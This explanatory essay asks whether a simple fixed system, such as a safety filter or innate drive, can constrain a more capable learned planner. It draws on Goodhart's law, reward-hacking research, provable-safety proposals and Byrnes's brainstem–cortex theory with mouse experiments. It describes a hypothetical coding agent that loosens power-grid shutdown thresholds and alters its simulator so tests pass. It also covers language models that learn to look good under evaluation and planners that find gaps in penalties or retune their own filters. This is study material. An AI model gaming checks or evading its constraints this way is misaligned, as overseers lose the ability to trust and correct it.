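# Can a simple fixed system reliably constrain a more capable learned planner?

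## What are a fixed substrate and a learned planner?

Many control systems, in animals and in machines, have two layers. One learns from experience and chooses what to do. The other is small, does not learn, and limits or directs the first. For example, after major surgery a patient may press a button on an infusion pump to get more morphine when the pain is severe. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the computer scientist Lui Sha describes the pump as a safety-critical device whose operator nobody could verify. The patient may be confused, or desperate enough to press the button every minute. The whole system has to be safe even when the patient acts unsafely, so such pumps typically enforce a minimum time between doses and a limit on the total.

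The pump's limits are a *fixed substrate*, the simple, unlearned part of a controller. Its rules do not change as the learned part gains experience. The patient plays the role of the *learned planner*, the part that acquires its knowledge and plans from experience. Brains may have the same layout. An essay in Asterisk magazine presents the theory of Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, that a mostly hardwired steering subsystem (the hypothalamus and brainstem) trains a learning subsystem that includes the cortex. In software, the planner may be a neural network that flies a drone, and the substrate may be a short program that checks each command before it reaches the motors.

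The planner is the more capable part because it knows more, predicts further ahead and has more options. The patient remembers which nurse comes at night and could ask a visitor for help. The pump registers only a button, a clock and a running total, which makes it easier to check. Sha measures a program's logical complexity by the number of states that someone has to check, and counts a program that has been formally verified (mathematically proved to meet its specification) as having none left. In this sense, a substrate is simple when people can establish beforehand what it will do in every case.

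A substrate is fixed if the planner cannot revise it. Engineers can still revise a filter between flights, and evolution revised the brainstem over many generations. Sha therefore requires that faults in the complex part be unable to corrupt the simple one. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* reports that Canadian regulation similarly requires complete separation between a nuclear plant's safety systems and its control systems.

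### Reinforcement learning

Researchers describe many artificial planners using terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. Take a person cycling home from work as an example. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, including the junction the cyclist has reached, the traffic and the rain. An *action* is anything the cyclist can do there, such as turning left or waiting. The *reward* is a number that follows each action, say minus 1 for every minute on the road and minus 500 for a fall. A *policy* is the rule a planner uses to pick an action in each state. The cyclist's policy might be to take the canal path in dry weather and the main road in wet weather. A neural network that turns a camera image into a steering angle is also a policy.

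A *Markov decision process* combines these pieces. It lists the possible states and actions and gives, for each state and action, the probability of every next state and the reward that comes with it. The present state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future. The board position in backgammon nearly meets this requirement, because it determines the odds of what can follow regardless of how the players reached it. For the cyclist, the state would have to include how worn the brakes are.

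The planner tries to maximise the *return*, the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, rather than just the next reward. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. A delay of ten steps shrinks a reward to about a thousandth of its value at γ = 0.5, but only to about nine-tenths at γ = 0.99. A planner with a high γ will therefore accept a loss now for a gain much later. To find out which actions lead to high returns, it also has to *explore* by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and some of these may be dangerous.

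The standard formalism assumes that the reward is computed outside the planner, where the planner cannot alter it at will. This modelling convention may not hold in real systems. A robot may be able to interfere with its own sensors, and an animal may find a drug that acts directly on the nerves that signal reward.

### Filters and drives

A substrate can act on a planner in two ways. A *safety filter* checks the planner's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. A *drive* is an innate signal, such as hunger or pain, that rewards or punishes what an animal does or thinks of doing, so that the animal comes to want some things and avoid others. A programmed reward has a similar effect on a machine. Similarly, parents can try to keep a small child away from pills by locking the cabinet or by buying pills with a bitter coating.

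The lock works from the first day, but the child still wants the tablets as much as before and may find the key, or other tablets in a grandmother's handbag. The bitter coating changes what the child wants, so the child dislikes the tablets in the handbag too. But the coating works only after a first taste, and it may fail if a tablet is sweet or if the child has a strong enough reason to swallow a bitter one.

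If a drive subtracts 8 from the planner's score for taking a dangerous short cut, the planner will still take it whenever the short cut gains more than 8. If a filter blocks the short cut, the planner has to take the best remaining option, however large the gain would have been. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review of filters computed from formal rules, explains that penalties during training can't ensure that the planner will never choose an unsafe action, even when it acts on the best of its knowledge, whereas blocking gives a formal guarantee. That guarantee holds only where the filter's model of the world is correct. If the model marks a dangerous state as harmless, the filter will let the planner enter it.

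A filter can be far simpler than the planner because its problem is easier. A filter that keeps a delivery drone from crashing needs the positions of buildings and other aircraft, but it doesn't need the temperature or even the destination.

Filters and drives therefore tend to fail in different ways. A filter fails where its rule or model has a gap, and a planner whose aims have not changed still has an incentive to reach that gap. A drive fails when the planner has learned the wrong aim. The planner then uses its full ability to pursue that aim, and nothing blocks it when it acts.

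### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A filter or a drive reacts to a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what it is there to protect. The pump limits milligrams of morphine to keep the patient breathing, and sweetness, rather than nourishment itself, rewards eating. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with exams. Marks normally go with knowledge, but students under enough pressure to score well will also consider cheating, which can raise their marks without adding to their knowledge.

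Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The mildest, which they call regressional, comes from random error in the proxy. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, and goal and error follow bell curves of equal width, then among cases picked for a high proxy score, error makes up on average half of the excess over the average score. The goal still improves, but by less than the score suggests. The extremal mechanism is worse because hard selection reaches conditions where the proxy's old relation to the goal no longer holds, as when a wind gauge under-reads in winds stronger than it was designed for. In the causal mechanism, somebody changes the measure without changing the goal, like a teacher who changes the grades. The adversarial mechanism requires a second agent with its own aims. The stock example, which may be a legend,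 is a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India that led people to breed cobras.

A capable planner can readily cause all but the mildest of these, because it can reach unusual states and tamper with measurements, and its aims may differ from the designer's. The damage also depends on the proxy's error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a result about the error's tail, the frequency of very large errors. As this tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, optimising the proxy further becomes useless and then harmful.

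Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the harm appears. They generated small artificial environments, such as grid mazes, and drew random pairs of reward functions. They mixed each pair in varying proportions to obtain proxies at different distances from the true reward, then optimised each proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell. This figure is for randomly generated rewards, which may be better or worse proxies than the ones people design. The drop was less severe in short-sighted planners, which fits the worry that foresight contributes to the problem.

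Language models show a similar curve. Developers commonly train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which answers people prefer, and then optimise the language model against it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which optimising against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered the language model's score from a more accurate reward model. Karwowski and colleagues note that the decline was gentler when the imperfect reward model was larger or had more training data, which counts against a substrate chosen mainly for its simplicity. The failure can also be hard to see because, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the language model seldom collapses outright and instead learns to look good under evaluation.

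In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy over outcomes. They prove that the proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information about the designer's real preferences for the result to stay above a safety threshold. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The quantity p is the chance that a capable agent aiming at the most attainable outcome would achieve it, so 1/p is roughly the number of safe alternatives the proxy has to cover in case the first ones prove impossible. For a realistic coding task, they suggest that there might be millions or billions of these alternatives, each taking perhaps terabytes to specify.

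One example is a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent that acted at random would do little harm because it would rarely get a code change accepted.

The theorem depends on the strong assumption that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of another. A second version relaxes this by letting outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the minimum stays very large. Neither version covers a filter that removes actions before the planner chooses. Marklund and colleagues also prove that moderate optimisation can help. Under a mild condition, some proxy with very little information improves on the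 starting point if the agent stays close enough to its uninformed behaviour.

### What "reliably" can mean

A constraint is reliable in the strongest sense if it holds for every possible planner. Sha describes a sorting system that meets this standard. A fast, unverified program rearranges a list. A small verified component lets it move items but not add, delete or alter any, and then checks in a single pass that the list is in order. If the check fails or the time runs out, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore correct whatever does the fast sorting, even a person. The restriction and the check together cover everything a correct answer requires, so the proxy matches the goal exactly, but most goals outside computing are harder to state in full.

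A weaker claim covers only planners trained in a particular way. Karwowski and colleagues prove that their rule for stopping training early avoids the Goodhart drop, but the proof doesn't cover planners trained past that point. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives another example, in which a filter can ensure that a drone eventually reaches its destination just by blocking moves that would make arrival impossible, such as draining the battery. This guarantee assumes that the learning program keeps trying every permitted action from time to time. Otherwise, the drone might hover in place and never arrive.

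When engineers call a system reliable, they often have a failure rate in mind. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on Sha's, defines reliability as the probability that a system works as specified for at least a time t. It gives the usual formula R(t) = e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. At one failure per 10,000 hours, a ten-hour flight has a 99.9% chance of having no failure. The formula assumes a constant rate, which suits random component faults better than it suits a learned planner. If the planner discovers situations where the filter fails and gains by entering them, the past failure rate is a poor guide to the future rate.

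### The circuit breaker and the loophole

People who think a simple substrate can suffice often have something like a circuit breaker in mind. A breaker opens when the current exceeds its limit, whether the current feeds a kettle or a supercomputer. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) apply this idea to machines far more intelligent than people. They argue that no intelligence can prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible, and that cheap hardware can check a proof it could never have found. They propose computers that run a program only if there is a proof that it meets its safety specification.

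The contrary intuition is that a stronger mind tends to find gaps in a rule written by a weaker one. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how this could happen without malice. A planner ranks plan X highest, and its designers add a penalty that they think excludes X and everything like it. The next-best plan may be X′, the plan most similar to X that escapes the penalty. Marklund and colleagues grant that designers can usually patch a particular failure once they have identified it, but worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

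Both intuitions can be right about the same device. A breaker protects against an overheated wire because the current has no other path to the appliance and excess current is very closely tied to overheating. It does nothing about a toaster that sets fire to a curtain while drawing its normal current. Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme likewise depends on the right specification, which they would have humans write with AI assistance. They suggest starting with targets that are easy to state, such as making it impossible to enter a computer without valid credentials, before trying ones like not driving humanity extinct. Much of the disagreement is about how many dangers resemble the overheated wire, where a measurable quantity is closely tied to the harm and the planner can't bypass the limit on it.

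## How do the hypothalamus and brainstem steer the cortex?

If Byrnes is right, every vertebrate brain contains a fixed system that directs a learned planner, and in humans the planner is much larger. He developed this account in a series of online posts about AI built on the same principles as the brain, which he revised in January 2026. The second post, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, sorts brain regions by whether they *learn from scratch*. At first, the signals from a region that learns from scratch help the animal no more often than random ones would, and they become useful only through learning. A neural network with random starting weights and an empty memory stick both fit this definition.

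Byrnes calls the cortex, striatum (a deep structure that helps to select actions), cerebellum, hippocampus and amygdala the *learning subsystem*. Together they make up about 90% of the human brain's volume. The rest is the *steering subsystem*, mainly the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord, and the hypothalamus, a small region that regulates hunger, temperature and hormones.

*Two subsystems*, the next post in the series, compares the steering subsystem to what programmers call business logic, such as the lines in a tax program that attach an extra form for companies in Texas. Each innate rule does a specific job. One produces goosebumps in the cold, and another responds to undernourishment by causing hunger, rewarding the cortex for getting food, lowering fertility and dulling pain. Some rules bypass the learning subsystem. In mice, a brainstem circuit that detects approaching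 birds connects directly to a circuit that makes the animal run, although mice can learn to suppress this escape.

The innate circuits steer mostly through the signals they send up to the learning subsystem. A reward signal indicates how well things are going. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts while a human's rewards gaining status, so similar learning machinery produces very different animals. Other signals are more informative because they indicate what a learned circuit's output should have been. The learning subsystem sends down movement commands and, in Byrnes's account, a large set of predictions.

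### How a drive can react to a plan

These predictions come from circuits that learn to anticipate an innate signal. In *The short-term predictor*, Byrnes uses the example of flinching. A person who keeps hitting their head in a certain low cave will start to flinch on entering it. Each blow triggers an innate pain signal. The predictor receives many other signals from around the brain and strengthens the connections to its output from those that tend to fire a fraction of a second before the pain. Evolution could supply the pain signal and the learning rule, but not a response to that particular cave.

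A *thought assessor* is a predictor of this kind whose inputs include the cortex's current thought. Asterisk reports that Byrnes expects there to be hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum and neighbouring areas, each predicting a different innate signal. One might predict goosebumps and another crying.

Suppose a child has never eaten halva, a sweet made from sesame. One assessor predicts sweetness, and its output V is 0 when the child thinks of halva. When the child bites into a piece, taste circuits in the brainstem detect sugar and send the assessor the signal r = 1. The assessor then moves a fifth of the way towards that signal:

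V ← V + 0.2(r − V)

Each tasting closes a fifth of the gap between V and 1, so the first five raise V from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.36, 0.49, 0.59 and 0.67. After n tastings, V is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. The rate of 0.2 is arbitrary, and real synapses follow messier rules, but the principle is the same.

A week later, in the bath, the child thinks of asking a grandmother for halva. There is no sugar on the child's tongue, but the neurons that represent halva are active, so the assessor's output is 0.67. The hypothalamus receives this number, which is on a scale that its innate rules already use. If those rules give 3 points per unit of expected sweetness when the child is hungry, the plan scores about 2 points. If they give half a point per unit when the child is full, it scores about a third of a point. In Byrnes's model, a thought that scores well persists and can start to control behaviour, while the brain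 drops a thought that scores badly and generates another. The drive has thus favoured a plan that involves a grandmother and a request, neither of which the hypothalamus can represent.

The assessor learned to predict sugar only a fraction of a second ahead, yet it responds to a plan that may take an hour. This works because the same concept, halva, is active both in the bath and when the bite happens, so a connection formed during the bite also applies to the plan.

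While the child walks to the grandmother's kitchen, the steering subsystem has no evidence of its own about sweetness. Byrnes proposes that it then returns the assessor's output as the training signal, so r equals V and the rule leaves V unchanged. If the child finds only unsweetened sesame paste in the tin, the tongue supplies r = 0, and V falls from 0.67 to 0.54. Later predictions can also train earlier ones. The first time the smell of the grandmother's stairwell comes just before the thought of halva, the smell's prediction rises from 0 to 0.13 (a fifth of 0.67). Reinforcement learning researchers call this temporal-difference learning.

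The substrate can therefore evaluate a situation independently of the planner only when its own senses detect something relevant. The rest of the time, its evaluation depends on the planner's forecasts. This lets a drive influence plans for the distant future, but the drive works properly only if the planner forecasts accurately and passes its forecasts on unaltered.

Separate predictions also let an innate rule override a learned dislike. In the Dead Sea salt experiment, rats learned that a cue preceded an unpleasantly strong dose of salt water. When they later became short of salt for the first time, they approached the cue eagerly, before tasting the salt water in that state. A single learned score for the cue would still have been negative. Byrnes proposes that one assessor predicted a salty taste, and an innate rule rated that prediction as good because the body lacked salt.

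*Social agency*, a post from May 2026, objects to a similar example in which Byrnes describes a hungry person planning to order a Swedish cake. It argues that the person is following a socially learned association between thinking about food and ordering it, rather than planning with a learned model of the world. The assessor would work either way, because it needs only an active thought. But if the objection is right, everyday eating shows less about how a drive works when a planner invents new ways to get sugar.

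### The interface problem

Brains process each sense at least twice. Vision has areas in the cortex and another in the brainstem, the superior colliculus. Taste has an area in the cortex and another in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. Byrnes argues in *Two subsystems* that an animal with innate reactions needs this duplication, which the neuroscientist David Linden has cited as an example of clumsy design. Genes can connect a fixed detector to a fixed reaction, but they can't connect the cortex's representation of a hawk to anything in particular, because which neurons come to represent hawks, if any do, depends on what the animal has seen.

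The innate detectors therefore have to be crude. The mouse's bird detector responds to an expanding dark blob in the upper part of the visual field. No innate circuit detects debt, school grades or soy sauce. As a general rule, Byrnes assumes that the steering subsystem cannot respond to a learned concept unless someone can explain how the information reached it.

Thought assessors are his main explanation, but they solve only part of the problem. The update rule needs a value for r, which the tongue and brainstem supply for sweetness. No sense organ detects human flourishing, so nothing can train an assessor to predict it directly. Proposals to build artificial planners this way have the same gap. Evolution faced a similar problem, because the genome cannot attach a reward to the concept of having many descendants. It cannot specify which neurons will represent that concept, and some people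 never form it. As Asterisk points out, a reward for reproductive success would also arrive too late to teach a young animal anything. Animals instead have innate rewards for proxies such as food, warmth, play and exploration.

Some innate reactions do extend to abstract matters. Asterisk describes Byrnes's theory of laughter, in which a circuit in the hypothalamus responds to slight signs of danger when the animal is otherwise safe. Tickling and peekaboo meet these conditions for a baby. An assessor then learns which situations tend to set off the circuit, and as the child understands more, these include jokes and awkward silences. Researchers have found circuits for this kind of laughter in tickled rats, but the extension to jokes is a conjecture.

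In a 2012 paper that Asterisk discusses, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman presented a computer model of how a crude cue might lead to a sophisticated concept. They proposed that infants have an innate detector for events in which one object sets another moving. The object causing the movement is usually a hand, so these events can teach a learner what hands look like. If the learner also has an innate face detector, it can then work out where people are looking by assuming that they tend to look at their hands.

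In both cases, the final concept depends on both the innate cue and the learner's experience. A baby who mostly saw mechanical grabbers move objects would presumably learn a different idea of a hand. The innate cue sets the starting point, and the result is reliable only in environments similar to the one where the cue evolved.

### What the anatomy supports

Several teams have catalogued the cells of the mouse brain by measuring which genes each cell uses and grouping similar cells into types. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) found the most types in the midbrain, the top of the brainstem. The hypothalamus came next, followed by the pons and medulla, which form the rest of the brainstem. This surprised many neuroscientists, who had expected the cortex to be at least as varied as any other region.

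In the preprint *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) explain the pattern using the two subsystems. They argue that learning regions grow by repeating the same few cell types, much as engineers enlarge a neural network by adding more of the same units. Steering regions grow by adding new types, because each innate behaviour needs its own circuit. Swallowing, for example, needs a brainstem circuit that activates dozens of muscles in sequence while tracking breathing and the contents of the mouth and stomach.

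Chen and Macosko describe both patterns as power laws, in which the number of types is proportional to the number of neurons raised to a power k. They put k below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. If k were 0.3, a region with ten times as many neurons would have twice as many types, and if k were 1.2, it would have 16 times as many.

The atlases give the account moderate support at best. They suggest that genes specify the steering regions in great detail, as Byrnes's theory requires, but they don't show that the cortex learns from scratch or that thought assessors exist. The interpretation also isn't independent of the theory, since Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the subsystem concept and thank him for help with the writing. The 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues that Asterisk cites in support of Byrnes comes from the same line of research.

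The number of cell types depends on how finely researchers divide the cells. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, sorted neurons into 5,205 clusters. They too found the most clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain, but the clusters there were more alike than those elsewhere. A single area of cortex contained more clusters than many of the small nuclei that make up these deeper regions.

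*Can We Explain Thousands of Molecularly Identified Mouse Neuronal Types?* (2024) cautiously concludes that models of how the brain is laid out can probably account for so many types and their positions. If so, some of the variety in the hypothalamus and brainstem may reflect how an embryo builds these regions rather than how many drives they contain. Evidence from primates is thinner. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* reports great variety in both regions but sampled only small parts of them.

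Stimulating particular cells gives more direct evidence that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain drives. Chen and Macosko list rodent studies in which activating specific cell groups produced thirst, itch, nausea or a state resembling social isolation. They also cite patients who felt despair or shame when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus.

The best evidence for the assessors comes from simpler or more specialised learners. Asterisk reports that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's main learning centre. This looks like a set of predictors, each with its own training signal. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a sung note matches the bird's memory of its tutor's song, so the training signal depends on something the bird has learned. Both findings fit Byrnes's scheme but don't establish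 it in mammals, and Asterisk, which is sympathetic to the theory, calls it “far from validated in its details”.

The cell atlases also suggest that the steering subsystem is simple only in some respects. It lacks learned concepts and long-range plans, but it may contain thousands of cell types with specialised jobs, and nobody can yet predict its behaviour in every case. If evolved drives need this much detail to work, a short list of artificial rewards may imitate them poorly.

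### Does the cortex start blank?

Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch, since they believe that evolution equipped it with specialised modules. Other researchers compare evolution to the pretraining of a neural network, which would mean that an animal is born with a partly trained cortex. Byrnes replies in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* that his claim is narrower than the blank slate. In his view, genes still determine the cortex's learning rules, its large-scale wiring and how fast each area learns, but they don't supply useful content.

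His evidence includes a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. He also points to the cerebellum, which has about 50 billion neurons of one small type. A genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify each of their connections. If the fine wiring is random, later circuits have to learn what the signals mean before they can use them.

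Evidence from newborns is hard to interpret, as Byrnes admits. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, because flashing lights and bursts of music also make them stick out their tongues. Even a real behaviour may be learned rather than innate. A three-month-old has had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn, and some learning may begin in the womb.

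A commenter on *The short-term predictor* suggests a compromise in which some predictors start with useful connections and then improve with experience. The commenter's example is the newborn opossum, which climbs into its mother's pouch and finds a teat after less than two weeks of gestation. Byrnes answers that the brainstem could manage this alone, perhaps by following a smell and turning at random when something is in the way. He cites a 1982 report that infant rats suckled normally after surgeons removed their cortex. The report gives his answer some support but doesn't show that the brainstem is enough, because the rats still had a striatum and cerebellum, which Byrnes also counts as learning from scratch.

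Byrnes adds that the compromise would change little, because nearly all the information in an adult brain would still come from learning. That is probably true for most concepts, but a few innate ones could matter a great deal to the interface problem. If genes could reliably place even a rough representation of another person's distress in the cortex, a drive could connect to it directly instead of relying on a cruder cue and a learned predictor.

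### How fixed is the steering subsystem?

The supposedly fixed regions also change with experience, and Byrnes gives several examples. When a mouse wins fights, a connection in its hypothalamus strengthens, which makes the mouse more aggressive. Rats that repeatedly run dangerously short of salt develop a lasting increase in their appetite for it. When an animal wears prism glasses that shift its view, the superior colliculus gradually realigns its maps of sights, sounds and eye movements.

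He compares such changes to a video game updating a player's score while the scoring rules stay the same. The mouse's circuit may need only one adjustable number, whereas the cortex has billions or trillions and can use them to represent almost anything. Chen and Macosko draw the same distinction and add that puberty, body fat and social dominance can shift the balance between drives.

This reply preserves the difference between the two subsystems, but it means a planner can influence the settings of its own drives. A mouse that picked only fights it could win would make itself more aggressive. People can go further with medicine. Someone who takes a GLP-1 drug to curb a craving is using a learned plan to adjust an innate drive. Chen and Macosko report that hundreds of cell populations in the steering subsystem carry the receptor these drugs act on. Doctors prescribe them for diabetes and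 obesity, and trials are testing them against addiction.

Byrnes's model allows for more drastic changes. He imagines a person who considers surgery on their own steering subsystem. The assessors would score this thought like any other, in terms of expected pain, pride and so on, and it might well pass the innate rules. Those rules contain no concept of a steering subsystem, so they cannot specifically protect it, and its main protection has been the skull and the difficulty of brain surgery.

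### The reptile brain

A small, old part of the brain directing a large, clever part may sound like the *triune brain*, a disputed model that the neuroscientist Paul MacLean developed in the 1960s and the astronomer Carl Sagan helped to popularise. The model holds that evolution added an emotional "limbic" layer to a reptilian core, and then a rational cortex on top. In a 2020 article, *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen argued that brains did not evolve by adding new layers to old ones, and that psychologists who contrast animal impulses with human reason rely on this mistaken account.

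Byrnes agrees that the triune theory is wrong. In *Two subsystems*, he notes that the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had forerunners of all three supposed layers. He instead divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. He thinks those early vertebrates had simple versions of both, which have since become more elaborate. The forebrain regions that mostly belong to the learning subsystem take up 22% of brain volume in frogs, 51% in chickens and 87% in humans.

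He also rejects the contrast between reason and impulse. In his account, compassion and curiosity depend on innate drives just as hunger does, and the cortex alone would produce no desires. A hunger striker's refusal to eat therefore reflects a conflict between two innate drives, one of them supported by more elaborate learned plans, rather than a rational cortex overcoming a primitive brainstem.

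These replies answer the evolutionary criticism, but dividing the brain into two parts may still be too simple. Byrnes originally counted the whole *telencephalon*, the front part of the brain that includes the cortex and striatum, as learning from scratch. In 2024 he removed the pallidum, a group of deep structures, after concluding that parts of it work more like an extension of the brainstem. He expects other small exceptions. The account can still hold with many exceptions as long as innate signals train the learned predictors, but each one makes it harder to say in advance which parts of a brain are fixed.

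## When can learning override an instinct, and when does the instinct win?

The same brainstem circuit makes a mouse run for shelter from an approaching bird or a dark disk expanding overhead. The superior colliculus detects the disk and activates the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that starts the run without help from the cortex. *Overwriting an instinct* (Mederos, Blakely and colleagues, 2025) traced how mice learn to suppress this escape.

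The experiment needed a barrier, because mice that can reach a shelter often keep fleeing for days. A mouse that has already hidden presumably learns little about what the disk would have done. Mederos and colleagues therefore shut the mice out of the shelter and showed them disks that began faint and became darker, and nothing bad happened. When the team then removed the barrier and showed six to ten disks at full contrast, untreated mice rarely ran.

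### The cortex retrains a gate

To find out which brain regions this learning needs, the team used light to silence chosen cells in genetically modified mice. They started with the higher visual areas, parts of the cortex that combine what an animal sees with its surroundings and past experience. Silencing these areas in untrained mice did not change how often the mice fled.

The team then silenced various brain regions and connections during or after training. One was the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus (vLGN), a small region deep in the brain whose cells mostly inhibit other cells, including those of the superior colliculus. P is the probability of a difference from the control mice at least as large as the one observed if the silencing had no effect.

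| What the team silenced | When | Treated / control mice | P | Did the mice still flee often? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher visual areas | During training | 7 / 6 | 0.003 | Yes |
| Higher visual areas | After training | 8 / 6 | 0.222 | No |
| Fibres from higher visual areas to the vLGN | During training | 11 / 8 | 0.003 | Yes |
| Fibres from higher visual areas to the superior colliculus | During training | 6 / 8 | 0.856 | No |
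| Fibres from primary visual cortex to the vLGN | During training | 7 / 8 | 0.973 | No |
| The vLGN itself | After training | 9 / 7 | 0.005 | Yes, until the light went off |

The mice needed the higher visual areas to learn to ignore the disk, but not to keep ignoring it afterwards. After learning, they needed the vLGN, which suggests that they had stored the memory there or further downstream.

Silencing the vLGN might simply make any mouse more nervous, so the team also targeted just the vLGN cells that receive input from the higher visual areas. Activating these cells stopped six untrained mice from fleeing (P = 0.004). Destroying them before training impaired learning in 11 mice, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker (P = 0.039).

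Before training, other cells, probably neighbours in the vLGN, inhibit the cells that receive this input. During training, endocannabinoids, which are cannabis-like compounds made by the brain, weaken that inhibition. The cells that receive the input then respond more strongly to the disk and can block the colliculus from starting a run. When the team prevented the vLGN from making endocannabinoids, six mice failed to learn (P = 0.0004). A drug that activated the endocannabinoid receptor in the vLGN stopped untrained mice from fleeing.

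The vLGN is not among the regions that Byrnes lists as learning from scratch. Alexander Heimel, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, told The Transmitter in *Subthalamic plasticity helps mice squelch innate fear responses* that the location of the change was a big surprise. The cortex had retrained part of the machinery that controls an innate response, so the machinery was not fixed in the way an engineer would want. A drone's safety filter would have the same weakness if the learned controller could raise the filter's alarm threshold after enough false alarms.

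The mice fled again as soon as the team silenced the vLGN, so training had left the escape pathway intact and changed a gate that can block the response. The experiment doesn't show that a mouse can close this gate whenever it would be useful. The mice learned after seeing many harmless disks, and the cortex may be unable to use the same route for other purposes.

### An override that the cortex has to maintain

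Some overrides still depend on the cortex after the animal has learned them. In *The Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Learned Modulation of Innate Olfactory Behavior* (Miyamoto, Stark and colleagues, 2024), thirsty mice could drink from two ports. One smelled of TMT, a compound in fox faeces that mice innately avoid, and the other of 2-phenylethanol, which attracts them. When both ports gave equal amounts of water, the mice spent more time at the 2-phenylethanol port.

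The team then made water drops ten times as frequent at the fox-scented port. They swapped the odours between the ports every day, so the mice had to follow the smell rather than remember a place. Within three days, about half of the mice spent at least one and a half times as long at the fox-scented port as at the other, and within six days 83% did. The mice kept this preference during tests without water. Mice that only smelled the fox odour (TMT) for five days avoided it as much as before, so the trained mice had probably not just got used to it.

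Next, the team silenced the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps animals update how much they value things. The trained mice shifted back towards the attractive odour, whether the team used light or a drug to silence the region, in groups of five to eight mice. Mice could still tell two neutral odours apart for a reward during silencing, so they could still smell and use a simple association.

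The mice that had learned to ignore the disk could do so without the higher visual areas, whereas these mice still needed their orbitofrontal cortex to override their innate preference. An override stored in the innate circuit can persist after the region that created it fails, but if the override depends on ongoing cortical activity, the innate preference returns when that activity stops.

The two experiments are only loosely comparable. The disk turned out to be harmless, but the fox odour may have remained unpleasant to mice that put up with it for water. The orbitofrontal cortex may have signalled that the smell meant water, rather than suppressing the aversion. The trained mice did show less activity than controls in several regions associated with fear and avoidance when they smelled TMT. But each group had only four mice, and Miyamoto and colleagues did not establish that the orbitofrontal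 cortex caused the reduction.

### Fear that returns by another route

A stored override can also be temporary. Conway, Autore and colleagues (2025), in *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses*, showed 14 mice the looming disk repeatedly over six days, after which they no longer froze or hid when it appeared. Psychologists call this unlearning through harmless exposure *extinction*. According to Dorfman, Subach and Scharf (2026), in *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia*, extinction creates a new memory that competes with the old fear rather than erasing it. Learned fears therefore often return after a few weeks or in a new place. But the mice's fear of the disk was still weak three weeks later, and when Conway and colleagues tested them in an unfamiliar room.

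A single session pairing the disk with a foot shock brought back part of the response. The next day, ten mice froze when they saw the disk, though they did not run for shelter. A shock alone did not have this effect, and neither did a shock paired with a disk that darkened without expanding, which had never frightened the mice. The original fear had apparently left a trace that made it easy to relearn.

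The renewed freezing depended on different cells from the original response. Some cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, respond to the disk the first time a mouse sees it. Silencing them at that point did not affect freezing. After the shock, silencing the same cells prevented freezing, and the mice froze again 90 seconds later, when the light used to silence the cells was off. Recorded responses to the disk in the colliculus and periaqueductal gray had largely disappeared during extinction and did not recover after the shock.

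Another measure, based on a protein that active cells produce, did show a recovery in these midbrain regions, so they may still have contributed. But the results suggest that a learned memory had taken over much of an instinct's role in making the mice freeze, which an observer could not have detected from the freezing alone.

### The breaking point of breath-holding

People can suppress breathing without any training, but not for long. *Breath-holding and its breakpoint* (Parkes, 2005) reviews experiments in which adults held their breath for as long as they could. In ordinary air, they rarely lasted more than a minute. Healthy adults seem unable to hold their breath until they faint, because they take a breath first, usually involuntarily.

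This breath normally comes well before oxygen falls to a dangerous level. In one experiment, five people filled their lungs and held their breath. When they had to breathe, the pressure of oxygen in the air from their lungs averaged 62 millimetres of mercury, against a normal level of about 100. People lose consciousness when the pressure of oxygen in their arteries falls below about 27.

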